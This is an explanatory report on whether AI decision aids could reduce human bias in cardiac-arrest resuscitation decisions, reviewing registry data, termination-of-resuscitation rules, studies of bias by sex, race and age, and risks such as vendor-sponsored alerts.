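# Do AI decision aids remove human bias from emergency resuscitation decisions, and what risks do they add?

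## Which decisions does a resuscitation involve, and where does AI come in?

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. The patient loses consciousness within seconds and, without treatment, dies within minutes. The first treatment is cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which uses chest compressions and breaths to keep blood moving until the heart restarts or the rescuers stop. Some patients also need an electric shock from a defibrillator. When the heart beats effectively again, doctors call it return of spontaneous circulation, but many of these patients still die or never wake up.

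Who gets this treatment, and for how long, depends on a series of decisions that people make quickly, often about a stranger. Engineers have built AI decision aids for most of these decisions. An AI decision aid is software that learns from data and gives an alert, a prediction or a recommendation to a person, who then decides. Supporters hope these aids will make decisions faster and more accurate. Some ethicists and engineers also hope they will make decisions fairer, by giving advice free of the stress, prejudice, self-interest and fear of lawsuits that distort human judgement.

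Most resuscitation attempts fail. CARES (2026), a US registry of cardiac arrests outside hospital, recorded 140,427 patients whom emergency crews tried to resuscitate in 2025. Of these, 22.8% regained sustained circulation, 10.5% left hospital alive, and 8.3% left with good or moderate brain function. For England, *Epidemiology of cardiac arrest Guidelines* (Smith, Skellett and colleagues, 2025) gives a 30-day survival rate of 9.5%. Patients whose hearts stop in hospital survive more often. In the UK 25.8% of them survive to discharge, and the American Heart Association's *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and ECC Science Treatment* (2025) puts the US figure for 2023 at 23.6%.

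These rates depend partly on how crews decide whether to attempt resuscitation. CARES excludes patients on whom no crew attempted it, and UK ambulance services attempt it in about 43,000 of the roughly 115,000 arrests that callers report each year. A service that attempts resuscitation in fewer hopeless cases will report a higher survival rate even if it saves no more people.

### From the emergency call to intensive care

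The typical patient in the US registry is a man in his sixties who collapses at home. Suppose his wife finds him and calls the emergency number.

The call-taker cannot see the patient and has to decide whether he is in cardiac arrest by asking if he is conscious and breathing normally. The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* sets minimum standards for US call centres, whose call-takers should recognise at least 75% of arrests, with a median time of under 90 seconds to recognition and under 150 seconds to the first compression. A false alarm does little harm. Among adults who receive compressions without being in arrest, about one in 50 is injured, and the study the association cites found only chest-wall injuries. A missed arrest can kill the patient, so a call-taker who is unsure has good reason to treat the call as an arrest.

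The wife then has seconds to decide whether to start CPR. She may know what her husband would want, but she probably knows little medicine and may be afraid of hurting him. Raffay, Wittig and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Ethics in Resuscitation*, acknowledge a duty to help but hold that nobody should force a bystander to perform CPR. Bystanders began CPR in 42.6% of the US cases in 2025. In England the ambulance takes a median of 7.2 minutes to arrive. The crew must then decide whether to start or continue CPR, often without a medical record or any idea of the patient's wishes.

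The next decision is whether to give a shock. Pads on the chest pick up the heart's electrical activity. A shock can restore a heartbeat in some rhythms, mainly ventricular fibrillation, where the heart muscle quivers instead of contracting, but not in asystole, the flat line. Only 18.5% of the US patients had a shockable rhythm when first checked, and half were in asystole. An automated external defibrillator, the kind found in public buildings, classifies the rhythm by itself. Paramedics and doctors with a manual device read the trace themselves, normally while pausing compressions for a few seconds.

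If the heart does not restart, someone has to decide when to stop resuscitation. That decision came at the scene for 43.4% of the US patients and in the emergency department for another 10.2%.

Suppose instead that the man's heart restarts and he reaches intensive care, still unconscious. His chances are now much better, though still poor. Among US patients in CARES data who arrived at a hospital, 36.9% of those with a sustained circulation before arrival survived to discharge, compared with 6.3% of those without. Over the following days, the doctors examine him, scan his brain and judge whether he will recover. If they expect that he won't, they may propose withdrawing life support. Raffay and colleagues consider this the medical team's decision, but they want the team to weigh the patient's values as well as benefit and harm, and to reach agreement with the family. Smith and colleagues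 cite data on 28,438 patients in 204 UK intensive care units between 2010 and 2017. Doctors withdrew life support from 37.9% of these patients, and 59.4% of those withdrawals came within 72 hours of admission.

His heart may also stop a second time, so staff want to know beforehand whether to give him CPR. His code status, an entry in the hospital record, shows this. A "do not attempt resuscitation" (DNAR) order means that he will not receive it. Raffay and colleagues give three possible grounds for such an order: the patient is dying of something CPR cannot reverse, the likely benefit is too small given the patient's own values, or the patient does not want CPR. The order can have conditions. For example, a frail patient might accept up to three shocks for a shockable rhythm but no CPR for any other rhythm.

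Code status is the only decision in the sequence that allows time to talk with the patient or a substitute decision maker. Raffay and colleagues advise doing so in the daytime unless an arrest is imminent. Code status decisions also affect more people than CPR does. About one in ten patients with an acute admission receives a DNAR order, while only 3 to 8% of patients who die in hospital receive CPR. When the record is missing or unclear, some patients get CPR they did not want, and some teams hesitate to resuscitate patients who did want it.

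### When to stop

Raffay and colleagues ask the whole team to take part in the decision to stop resuscitation and to weigh the duration of CPR, the patient's values and any reversible cause. Their rough threshold for stopping is 20 minutes of asystole despite advanced treatment, with no reversible cause and no other reason to continue. According to the guideline, physicians cannot reliably predict who will survive, and some may stop too early.

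Termination-of-resuscitation rules are an attempt to do better. Each is a short checklist that identifies patients in whom continued CPR is very unlikely to succeed. The basic life support rule, as Husain, Chalek and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Termination of Resuscitation Rules in Detroit*, describe it, applies to adults whose arrest has no traumatic cause and has three criteria:

- no member of the ambulance crew witnessed the arrest;
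- nobody delivered a shock;
- spontaneous circulation did not return.

If all three hold, the crew may stop. The "universal" rule uses the same criteria for crews with more advanced training.

Smyth, Gunson and colleagues (2024), in *Termination of Resuscitation Rules and Survival Among Patients With Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, pooled the evidence on such rules from 43 studies. For the universal rule, and for 1,000 patients of whom 100 would survive with continued treatment, their estimates come out like this:

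| | Patients who would die anyway | Patients who would survive |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria met: stop | 562 | 12 |
| Criteria not met: continue | 338 | 88 |

Three measures in this table recur throughout the literature on AI decision aids. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags. A case here is a patient who will die, so sensitivity is 562 out of 900, or about 62%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test leaves unflagged, which is 88 of the 100 potential survivors, or 88%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, which is 562 out of 574, or about 98%. It is this high partly because nine in ten patients die whatever the crew does, and even with a value this high, 12 of every 100 potential survivors would be lost.

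A rule can gain specificity by giving up sensitivity. Under the stricter advanced life support rule, crews would wrongly stop resuscitating 4 of the 1,000 patients instead of 12, but would continue with 669 who die anyway instead of 338. Statistics cannot settle which rule is better, because that depends on how many futile journeys to hospital one more survivor is worth. The priorities are the reverse of those for emergency calls, where missing a case is far worse than raising a false alarm.

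Smyth and colleagues found no randomised trial and rated the certainty of the estimates as very low. Several of the studies come from ambulance services that already stopped resuscitation early on some patients, whose deaths then matched the prediction even if longer treatment might have saved them. "Circulation did not return" is also harder to establish at the scene than from a finished record, because at the scene it depends on how long the crew keeps trying.

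Raffay and colleagues nonetheless allow the rules for adults outside hospital, once each service has checked them on its own patients, but reject them for children and for arrests in hospital. Smyth and colleagues are more doubtful and think even the universal rule may not suit services that take few patients to hospital and have a survival rate above 8%. The average survival rates in the US and England are both above that level. In Japan, according to *Reevaluating basic life support termination criteria using post-arrival data*, the law bars ambulance crews from stopping resuscitation at the scene unless there are definitive signs of death such as rigor mortis, so they take nearly every patient to hospital.

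### Which aids exist, and which are in use

| Decision | Kind of aid | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the arrest | Software that listens to the call and alerts the call-taker | Randomised trial on live calls |
| Starting CPR | Language models that coach the bystander | Comparison with recorded calls |
| Giving a shock | Rhythm analysis in defibrillators | Routine use; AI versions that work during compressions are still in studies |
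| Stopping | Outcome prediction during CPR | Tests on past patients' data |
| Continuing or withdrawing life support | Prediction of survival and brain recovery | Tests on past patients' data |
| Setting code status | Patient preference predictors, which estimate what a patient who cannot speak would have chosen | Studies |

Rhythm analysis is the oldest of these and the only one that the public already relies on. *Machine learning innovations in CPR* (Islam, Rjoub and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that automated defibrillators meet diagnostic standards in real arrests and that most errors come from the people operating them. Machine learning might make it possible to read the rhythm while compressions continue. Rescuers pause compressions because they distort the signal, and blood stops flowing during the pause. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop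 and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 15,479 recordings from 2,058 patients under mechanical compression. It told shockable rhythms, asystole and organised rhythms apart with 88% accuracy, so it was wrong on roughly one recording in eight, which is a lot when an error may mean a missed shock.

Puticiu and colleagues describe a model for deciding when to stop CPR in hospital, where no checklist is reliable enough to use. It updates the patient's prognosis minute by minute during CPR, and its developers used data from nearly 50,000 patients. Its area under the curve for survival was between 0.73 and 0.80. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model with a score in that range can sort patients into groups with better and worse prognoses, but it seems a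 weak basis for ending one person's treatment.

Models for intensive care score higher. One, built on more than 55,000 cases in the Swedish registry, reached 0.96 for brain outcome using ten facts known at hospital admission, including the first heart rhythm and the level of consciousness. Puticiu and colleagues suggest that such models could supply objective, reproducible criteria for withdrawing life support, but in the same review they say that these prognostic scores are not designed for decisions about individual patients. It is safer not to use the models for those decisions, at least until someone has tested one on patients whose doctors are still deciding whether to withdraw life support.

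Few teams have tested any of these aids that way. Silva, Pretto and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, reviewed 59 studies and found only four that clearly tested their model on data from outside the hospitals that supplied the training data. Twenty of the 59 deal with prognosis after the arrest, six with support during CPR and three with recognition and the emergency response. Practical progress has not matched the number of studies: the small recognition group includes the Copenhagen call-listening system, which has had a live trial, while the large prognosis group consists mostly of work on old records. None of the review's six categories concerns what patients want. Language models are newer still. ChatCPR, which coaches bystanders, is a proof of concept that its developers compared with dispatchers on 12 recorded calls, according to UC San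 Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*.

Miles, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, found 236 publications on AI across ambulance and other out-of-hospital care. Fewer than 15% report a working clinical deployment, and fewer than 5% report sustained use with an evaluation. Their search ran only to the end of 2024, so both shares may be higher now. Semeraro, Schnaubelt and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 System Saving Lives*, judge the new AI tools "not yet ready for widespread, routine clinical implementation" and would confine them to research projects and controlled settings.

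### Bias, noise and justified difference

The hope that software will make these decisions fairer needs a definition of unfairness, because patients can receive different treatment for quite different reasons.

Bias is a systematic difference in decisions that neither patients' prognoses nor their wishes justify. For example, women receive CPR from bystanders less often than men. Raffay and colleagues connect this with unease about physical contact and with social norms, which don't affect whether compressions would help.

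Noise is unsystematic variation. The same guideline reports large differences between physicians in how they decide to stop resuscitation. If one doctor would stop after 20 minutes and a colleague would continue for 40 with the same patient, the length of the attempt depends on who is on duty, even if no group of patients is worse off on average.

Other differences are justified by prognosis. A team has reason to persist longer when the patient has a shockable rhythm, because 52.9% of these patients survive to discharge in UK hospitals, compared with 11.5% of those in asystole.

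A raw gap between two groups of patients can contain all three, and separating them requires knowing each patient's prognosis and wishes. Registries hold some information about prognosis but very little about wishes, so a claim of bias is harder to prove or dismiss than it may appear from the percentages alone. Software that always returns the same output for the same input will reduce noise wherever staff follow it, but it can also apply a bias consistently.

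## How do human biases affect resuscitation decisions?

Whether software could make resuscitation fairer depends partly on how unfair it is now. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking staff what influences them and by searching registries for gaps between groups of patients, though a few have run experiments. There is good evidence that doctors disagree about the same patient, and that a patient's age affects their decisions beyond what it implies about prognosis. Some raw gaps by sex and race are large, but most shrink or become hard to interpret on closer inspection.

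### What staff say influences them

Milling, Kjær and colleagues (2022), in *Non-medical factors in prehospital resuscitation decision-making*, reviewed 27 papers in which ambulance staff and emergency doctors describe what affects their decisions besides the medical facts. Staff work harder and longer on younger patients. They carry on because the family begs them to, or to give relatives time to take in the death. In Lebanon, 70% of 258 volunteer ambulance workers gave bystanders' reactions as a reason for prolonging CPR. Of 1,000 Spanish emergency doctors and nurses, 32% would start or continue obviously futile CPR to acknowledge the efforts of a bystander who had begun it, and 27% would at least sometimes do so for training. A third of about 2,300 ambulance staff in Chicago feared stopping too early. Staff also cite bad weather, tiredness at the end of a shift, threats from relatives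 and worry about complaints.

Most of these pressures lead staff to continue resuscitation for longer. The main exceptions are when the patient looks frail or worn out, or when staff expect the patient to have a poor quality of life afterwards. In both cases, staff are more inclined to stop.

Milling and colleagues object to only some non-medical factors. They say staff should avoid being swayed by social status, the location of the arrest and their own biases, because these conflict with justice. The evidence on social status is thin. Fieldwork in Paris and New York found that a patient's perceived social value influenced crews, while staff in Oslo said they noticed status but did not act on it. The case for ignoring location is less clear than the case for ignoring status, because a nursing-home address gives some information about prognosis.

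Milling and colleagues want staff to make more use of one non-medical factor, the patient's wishes. In one US survey, 95% of paramedics thought crews should honour a written directive. In another, 43% of ambulance staff would give CPR rather than lose time looking for a DNAR order. In a Canadian system whose rules made resuscitation mandatory, 63% of those surveyed would resuscitate despite the order.

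None of the 27 papers mentions the patient's sex as an influence. That could mean sex has no effect, or that staff don't notice the effect or don't want to admit it. Interviews can't settle this, because people who sincerely believe they treat everyone alike will say so. In *Equal cardiac arrest care*, Årestedt, Israelsson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 nurses and physicians at a Swedish county hospital, who described starting CPR as automatic and the same for everyone. The clinicians also said that in places known for drug use, staff might at first assume an unconscious person is intoxicated, which delays recognition of the arrest.

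Age is the factor staff admit to most readily. The Swedish clinicians named it as the strongest influence on their decisions, and one recalled attempts to resuscitate children that continued for hours after there was no chance of survival. Most paramedics interviewed for *Negotiating grey areas* (2024) said that age affected their view of a patient's chances, although their guidelines do not mention it. One crew began to hurry when a bystander told them the patient was in her fifties, younger than they had expected. Paramedics also looked for a DNAR form because a patient was older. If crews look for the form mainly when patients are older, they will more often miss a younger patient's refusal.

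Some of this is reasonable, because older patients do survive less often, but hours of CPR on a child nobody expects to live are harder to justify by prognosis. Not all doctors say they are influenced in these ways, though. *Factors influencing termination of resuscitation in children* (Campwala, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) identified 78 non-medical factors in interviews with 17 emergency physicians at a US children's hospital. Most said that the child's age made no difference, and all said the same of cost and legal risk. Several admitted to prolonging an attempt because the parents insisted.

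### The same patient, different doctors

When several doctors judge an identical case, any variation in their answers comes from the doctors. In *Doctors Are Inconsistent in Estimating Survival after CPR*, Kidd, Honney and colleagues (2019) gave six short written cases to 137 doctors at two English hospitals, all of whom make do-not-attempt-resuscitation (DNAR) decisions. On one case, 56 would resuscitate, 54 would not, and 27 gave no answer. Their estimates of that patient's chance of survival ranged from under 1% to 95%. The doctors agreed on only one case, where all 109 who answered would resuscitate, but their survival estimates still ranged from 1% to 95%.

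Some of the disagreement was about prognosis. In the evenly split case, the median survival estimate was 20% among doctors who would resuscitate and 5% among those who would not. In another case, the median was 1% in both groups, but 7 doctors would resuscitate and 105 would not. These doctors seem to have disagreed about whether a 1% chance was worth taking. A better prediction might reduce disagreement in the first case but would do little to reduce it in the second.

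The survey probably overstates the noise in doctors' decisions on a real ward. The cases gave little clinical detail, and the doctors could not talk to the patient or the family. Kidd and colleagues also collected the doctors' answers in 2013, a year before an English court ruling required hospitals to consult patients about DNAR orders in most circumstances.

Ozer, Alon and colleagues (2019), in *Culture and personal influences on cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, looked for personal characteristics that might explain such differences. They asked hospital physicians in Israel, Indonesia and Mexico whether they had ever decided, without consulting another professional, not to start CPR on a patient they did not know. Of 617 respondents, 158 (25.6%) said they had. The share was 34.9% in Mexico and 22.1% in Israel.

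Ozer and colleagues report the influence of each characteristic as an odds ratio, which most of the studies below also use. The odds of an event are the number of people for whom it happened divided by the number for whom it did not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. An adjusted odds ratio also accounts statistically for other differences between the groups. Religious or orthodox physicians had an adjusted odds ratio of 2.12 for having withheld CPR in this way, and Mexican physicians had one of 1.84.

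The religious finding is weak evidence. Milling and colleagues cite two surveys that found no link between religiosity and views on resuscitation. Ozer and colleagues recruited whoever was at staff meetings and conferences, and they had no information about the patients. Physicians who have attended more cardiac arrests have also had more chances to withhold resuscitation. Those who knew more about resuscitation were also more likely to have withheld it, which may simply be good judgement.

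Records of real decisions avoid some of these problems. *Factors associated with physician decision making on withholding cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Zajic, Zoidl and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,247 cardiac arrests that 61 emergency physicians attended around Graz, Austria, between 2010 and 2018. It excluded patients with obvious signs of death. The physicians withheld CPR in 327 cases (26%), meaning they never started it or stopped within three minutes of arriving.

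Most predictors of the physicians' decisions also predict survival: the patient's age, the heart rhythm, known cancer and the time the physician took to arrive. The strongest predictor was whether the ambulance crew had already begun CPR. Physicians withheld CPR in about 15% of cases where the crew had begun it and in 89% where the crew had not. Part of the reason may be that stopping CPR is harder than not starting it. But Austrian crews must begin CPR unless they find definite signs of death or a valid DNAR order, so a crew that had not begun may have had a good reason.

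The decision to attempt CPR also depended on the individual physician. After adjustment for the patient and the scene, the middle half of the physicians ranged from 26% below the typical odds of attempting CPR to 36% above. For a comparable patient, a physician at the top of that range had nearly twice the odds of one at the bottom. Patients' recorded wishes rarely affected the decision, since only 23 of the 1,247 patients had a DNAR order, and three of those 23 received CPR anyway.

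Hospitals also differ in how long they continue CPR. In *Characteristics of Pediatric In-Hospital Cardiac Arrests and Resuscitation Duration*, O'Halloran, Morgan and colleagues (2024) used a North American registry to measure how long staff continued CPR on children whose circulation never returned. Median durations at the 81 hospitals ranged from 15 to 53 minutes. Children at the quarter of hospitals with the shortest attempts had lower adjusted odds of surviving to discharge than those at hospitals in the middle of the range, which suggests that some teams stop too soon. After the researchers adjusted for patient differences, the hospitals with the longest attempts did no better than those with the shortest.

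### Women and men

In Graz, physicians withheld CPR from 36% of women and 20% of men. Age and nursing home residence may explain some of this gap. The patients from whom physicians withheld CPR had a median age of 85, against 72 for the rest, and Austrian women live longer than men and more often end up in nursing homes. After adjustment, women's odds of receiving CPR were 0.54 times men's, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.28 to 1.04. Because that range includes 1, Zajic and colleagues do not count sex as a predictor.

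The result is uncertain rather than reassuring, because the best estimate is still that women had about half the odds. Zajic and colleagues also widened their intervals to account for testing many factors at once, so a conventional interval might have excluded 1.

*Sex Disparities in Resuscitation Quality Following Out of Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Delardes, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024), a larger Australian study, analysed 10,161 resuscitation attempts in the state of Victoria, 3,216 of them on women. Pads on the chest recorded the compressions, so the comparison did not depend on the paramedics' own account. The median depth was 5.8 cm and the median rate 115 a minute for both sexes. Paramedics do not seem to share bystanders' hesitation to press on a woman's chest.

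The duration of the attempt did differ. Among patients who died at the scene, paramedics stopped after a median of 14 minutes for women and 24 for men. How much of this ten-minute gap is bias depends on what one adjusts for:

| Comparison among patients who died at the scene | How much sooner paramedics stopped for women |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10 minutes |
| Adjusted for age, cause and location of the arrest | 4.82 minutes |
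| Also adjusted for first rhythm, whether a bystander saw the collapse, and bystander CPR | 1.05 minutes |

The last adjustment has such a large effect mainly because women were half as likely as men to have a shockable rhythm (16% against 32%), and paramedics have good reason to keep trying when a patient has one. The remaining difference is about a minute, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero. Delardes and colleagues had no data on frailty or other illnesses, which might explain it.

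Adjusting for initial rhythm can hide unequal treatment that happened before the crew arrived. A shockable rhythm tends to deteriorate into asystole while the patient waits for help. If bystanders are slower to help women, some women will have a worse rhythm by the time the crew arrives, and the effect of the delay will appear in the adjusted results as a difference in prognosis. The paramedics would then be treating these women fairly, but the delay would already have harmed them. In Victoria this effect is probably small, because 72% of women and 74% of men received bystander CPR.

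Other gaps remained after the fuller adjustment. Women whose hearts restarted waited a minute longer than men for a full heart tracing and had lower odds of going to a hospital that could unblock a coronary artery at any hour (adjusted odds ratio 0.67). Both gaps concern care after resuscitation, when staff have more discretion than during compressions. Delardes and colleagues suggest that crews may implicitly assume women are less likely to need specialist heart care.

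Evidence on how long resuscitation attempts last in hospitals is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to give up sooner on female patients. O'Halloran and colleagues cite earlier research in which adult women received longer attempts than men when circulation did not return. In their own data on 3,859 children, attempts lasted 1.19 minutes longer for boys than for girls, a difference well within the range of chance.

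### Race and DNAR orders

The largest recent study of race is *Race and Ethnicity and Early Do Not Attempt Resuscitation Orders* (Raymond-King, Wan and colleagues, 2026). It followed 93,843 adults whom staff at more than 350 US hospitals had successfully resuscitated from cardiac arrest between 2018 and 2023, and counted how many received a do-not-attempt-resuscitation (DNAR) order soon afterwards. It excluded patients who already had a DNAR order before the arrest.

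| Patients | Order within 12 hours | Order within 72 hours | Adjusted odds ratio, 12 hours | Survived to discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25.3% | 37.4% | 1 (reference) | 39.0% |
| Black | 21.4% | 32.7% | 0.74 | 33.7% |
| Hispanic | 22.2% | 33.2% | 0.90 | 34.5% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21.3% | 33.4% | 0.78 | 34.2% |

The gap for Black patients widened when Raymond-King and colleagues adjusted for age, illness, the details of the arrest and other factors, with the odds ratio falling from 0.80 to 0.74. Black patients were younger on average, but more of them had kidney failure and fewer had a shockable rhythm. The sample was large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation (the confidence interval for the adjusted ratio was 0.69 to 0.79).

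The meaning of this figure is much less clear. If 253 of 1,000 White patients receive an order within 12 hours, an odds ratio of 0.74 implies about 200 orders among 1,000 comparable Black patients, or about 50 fewer. At least three things could explain that difference.

The patients or their families may have wanted CPR. Raymond-King and colleagues cite research in which Black patients were less likely than White patients to have advance directives or to choose a DNAR order in hospital, for reasons including religion and culture. If such wishes explain the whole gap, it is justified, and closing it would override those wishes.

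A family may have refused a do-not-resuscitate order because they did not trust the hospital to keep treating the patient properly once it was in place. Staff should respect that refusal like any other. But the family might have chosen differently if they had trusted the hospital, and if their mistrust comes from earlier bad treatment, the health system helped cause the refusal that staff now record as the family's preference.

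Or clinicians may have treated Black and White patients differently. They might never raise the subject with a Black family because they assume the family will want everything done, or they might explain the prognosis less fully. Bias could also lead them to suggest an order to White families too early.

The registry records the time of the order but nothing about the conversation before it, so all three would leave the same entry. Adjusting for more medical facts therefore can't separate them. Raymond-King and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research on how families and clinicians reach these decisions. Recordings of the conversations would help, as would a record of each patient's wishes from before the arrest.

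It is unclear which group the gap harms. Guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours after the heart restarts before predicting whether the brain will recover, yet nearly a quarter of all patients in the study had a do-not-resuscitate order within 12 hours. An early order can lead staff to hold back other treatment from someone who might have lived, which would put White patients at greater risk. But if Black families are not discussing resuscitation with staff at all, Black patients may undergo CPR that they would have refused.

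Early orders do not appear to explain why fewer Black patients survive. White patients receive more of these orders, so they would be expected to survive less often if the orders were causing many deaths, but they survive more often. Among patients with an early order, Raymond-King and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between Black and White patients.

O'Halloran and colleagues expected a child's race to affect how long staff continued CPR, but found no such effect for Black children, who received 0.65 minutes more than White children after adjustment (confidence interval from 1.61 minutes less to 2.90 more). Children in the "other or unknown" race category received 3.67 minutes less. That category combines Native American and Pacific Islander children with children whose race was not recorded, so the difference is hard to interpret.

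The same study found that Black and White children tended to be treated at different hospitals. Of the arrests among Black children, 28% took place at the hospitals with the shortest resuscitation attempts and 11% at those with the longest. For White children, the figures were 19% and 21%. Children of different races can therefore receive different care even when each team treats all its patients alike, and correcting the prejudices of individual clinicians would not remove that inequality.

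American results on race may not apply in other countries. Årestedt and colleagues cite a Swedish registry study that found no significant difference in treatment between patients from the Middle East or Africa and Nordic patients. They also cite Swedish data in which hospital patients of higher socioeconomic status were more likely to receive timely CPR.

### Experiments that change only the patient

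In an experiment, unlike in a registry study, researchers can keep the illness and prognosis fixed, change the patient's race or age, and see whether the decision changes. Few such experiments deal with resuscitation, and those on race are small.

At a simulation centre in Pittsburgh, 33 hospital physicians each treated two simulated patients, one Black and one White, with equally advanced cancer and dangerously low oxygen. In the paired comparison of 32 physicians, 5 put the Black patient on a ventilator and 4 the White patient, while 16 chose comfort care alone for the Black patient and 19 for the White patient. None of the differences was statistically significant. Yet the physicians thought a Black patient in this condition was less likely to want a DNAR order than a White one, putting the chances at 51% and 60%.

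With so few physicians, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Most of the physicians also asked the patient about going on a ventilator, so they had less need to rely on their assumptions. In cardiac arrest the patient can't answer, so physicians may rely more on what they believe "such patients" want.

The wider literature on race shows a similar mismatch. According to *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, observational studies generally link doctors' implicit bias to worse care for Black patients, while experiments with written cases have often found no effect on decisions. The observational results may reflect other differences between patients. Written cases may also miss bias that affects decisions in an emergency, because doctors answering a questionnaire may guess its purpose and have time to think, which doctors treating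 a cardiac arrest do not.

The experimental evidence is stronger for age, at least at the start of life. In one survey, 524 physicians and students considered a very premature baby, a full-term newborn and a two-month-old with identical chances of survival and disability. Of the respondents, 97% said resuscitation was in the two-month-old's best interest, compared with 87% for the full-term newborn and 69% for the premature baby. Neither prognosis nor the patient's wishes can explain that gap, so it meets the definition of bias about as clearly as any result in this field. Only 32% said the same of an 80-year-old, but that patient was already seriously impaired, so the comparison is less clear.

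The way a case is presented can change the decision to resuscitate. In another experiment, 279 people who care for newborns read about a premature birth. When they learned only that the baby was at 24 weeks' gestation, 21% would resuscitate. When they saw only survival and disability statistics, 51% would, although the real outlook at 24 weeks was at least as good as those statistics. Either the respondents did not know the true figures, or the words "24 weeks" made them reluctant even if they did. Accurate numbers would help in the first case, but perhaps less in the second.

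Focusing on a prognosis can also lead doctors to neglect other considerations. In a randomised trial with a written case, intensive care doctors who had to record how well they expected the patient to be functioning in three months were 49% more likely to intend to discuss withdrawing life support with the family. The patient's values made no difference to that intention. An aid that supplies a prognosis and leaves out the patient's wishes could therefore make doctors' decisions more consistent without bringing them closer to what the patient wanted.

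## Would software be free of time pressure, self-interest and fear of lawsuits?

Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues (2021), in *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, argue that an algorithm can make suggestions that fit a patient's preferences and likely outcome, uncompromised by stress, time pressure, personal bias, conflicts of interest or fear of legal consequences. They contrast this with current practice, which they consider poor, citing an English audit's figure of almost 40,000 patients a year who receive DNAR orders without their own consent or their families' knowledge.

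Biller-Andorno and colleagues' claim that software would be free of time pressure, self-interest and fear of lawsuits applies only to the algorithm. Before a recommendation affects a patient, a company has designed the software, a hospital has bought it and a clinician has read the output, and each of them can bring those pressures back. The proposal is otherwise cautious. The tool would estimate what the patient would have chosen, and it would advise but never replace a conversation. Biller-Andorno and colleagues also warn that a badly designed system could reinforce existing flaws and add new ones.

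### What the Swiss clinicians said

In summer 2019, Biller-Andorno and colleagues interviewed seven physicians and four nurses at a Swiss university hospital. The hospital has recorded code status systematically since 2013 and offers patients trained help with planning their care, so it should be better than most at resuscitation decisions.

The staff nonetheless described several of the distortions that software is supposed to avoid. They said that busy junior doctors sometimes decide a patient's code status themselves, and that someone may write in the chart that the team will raise the subject later, but nobody does. One interviewee said that some professional groups do not want anyone to die after their operation, because it "does not look good in the statistics". The same person remembered entering a DNAR order and being told by a surgeon that this was not possible.

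This is one person's view of other people's motives, and surgeons can have a better reason for objecting. Anaesthesia and invasive procedures can stop the heart, and staff at the hospital recalled successfully resuscitating patients with DNAR orders after such complications. A patient who refused CPR because of a poor general outlook might accept it for an arrest that the procedure caused.

The interviewees were open to software, though they were responding to an idea rather than a tool they had used. One liked the idea of a "digital second opinion" that relied more on facts than opinions. This clinician said colleagues sometimes take offence when someone questions their judgement, and that a conflicting suggestion from the tool would make it easier to start the discussion. The software could help in this way even if it were biased or wrong, as long as the discussion took place.

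### Time pressure

Software does not get tired at the end of a shift, but the person using it may still be in a hurry. One interviewee pointed out that somebody would have to run to the nurses' station, open the system and read the answer. If the answer was to resuscitate, a minute would have passed and, by this clinician's estimate, survival would have fallen by 10%. If that is a relative reduction from the UK in-hospital survival rate, it means two or three fewer survivors per 100 patients.

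A team can avoid most of this loss by starting compressions while a colleague checks the screen. The software would then advise on whether to stop, which staff may find harder than not starting. Such a tool seems more useful earlier, when doctors are setting the code status and have time to question the result. *Patient preference predictors revisited*, a later paper with Biller-Andorno as corresponding author, treats usefulness in urgent decisions as a design problem that developers have yet to solve. Its main example is intensive care after severe brain injury, where doctors usually have more time than in a cardiac arrest.

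Haste also affects the information that software receives. At the Swiss hospital, intensive care used a different record system from another department and relied only on its own prescription sheet. An interviewee also reported errors when staff transferred data between systems. If a hurried doctor enters "CPR yes" as a placeholder, software that reads the record will treat it as the patient's choice. The software may calculate in a fraction of a second and without stress, but its result will still depend on whether the doctor had time to discuss CPR with the patient.

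Time pressure can also change how people use a correct prediction. Vicent, Salguero-Bodes and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit*, warn that staff who have to act quickly may give too much weight to numbers that look objective. In an emergency, staff can easily take in a survival estimate of 4%, but they need longer to consider how uncertain it is and whether the model suits the patient.

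### Developers, hospitals and insurers

Software has no career to protect, but people with their own interests choose what it predicts, when it alerts staff and how they should respond. The clearest examples come from other parts of health care.

Practice Fusion, a US company that sold electronic health records, let a drug company pay for advice that its software gave doctors. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), the company admitted soliciting nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer for an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department helped design the alert. The government also alleged that drug companies chose the guidelines behind various alerts, set the criteria for showing them and sometimes wrote the text. Practice Fusion settled those civil claims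 without a finding of liability.

A doctor who saw such an alert had no obvious way of knowing that a drug company had paid for it. The developer of a resuscitation aid makes similar choices about criteria and wording, and a manufacturer of resuscitation equipment, for example, might have an interest in those choices. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required it to get an independent body's approval before using any sponsored alert. Hospitals could ask for similar checks on resuscitation aids before there is a scandal.

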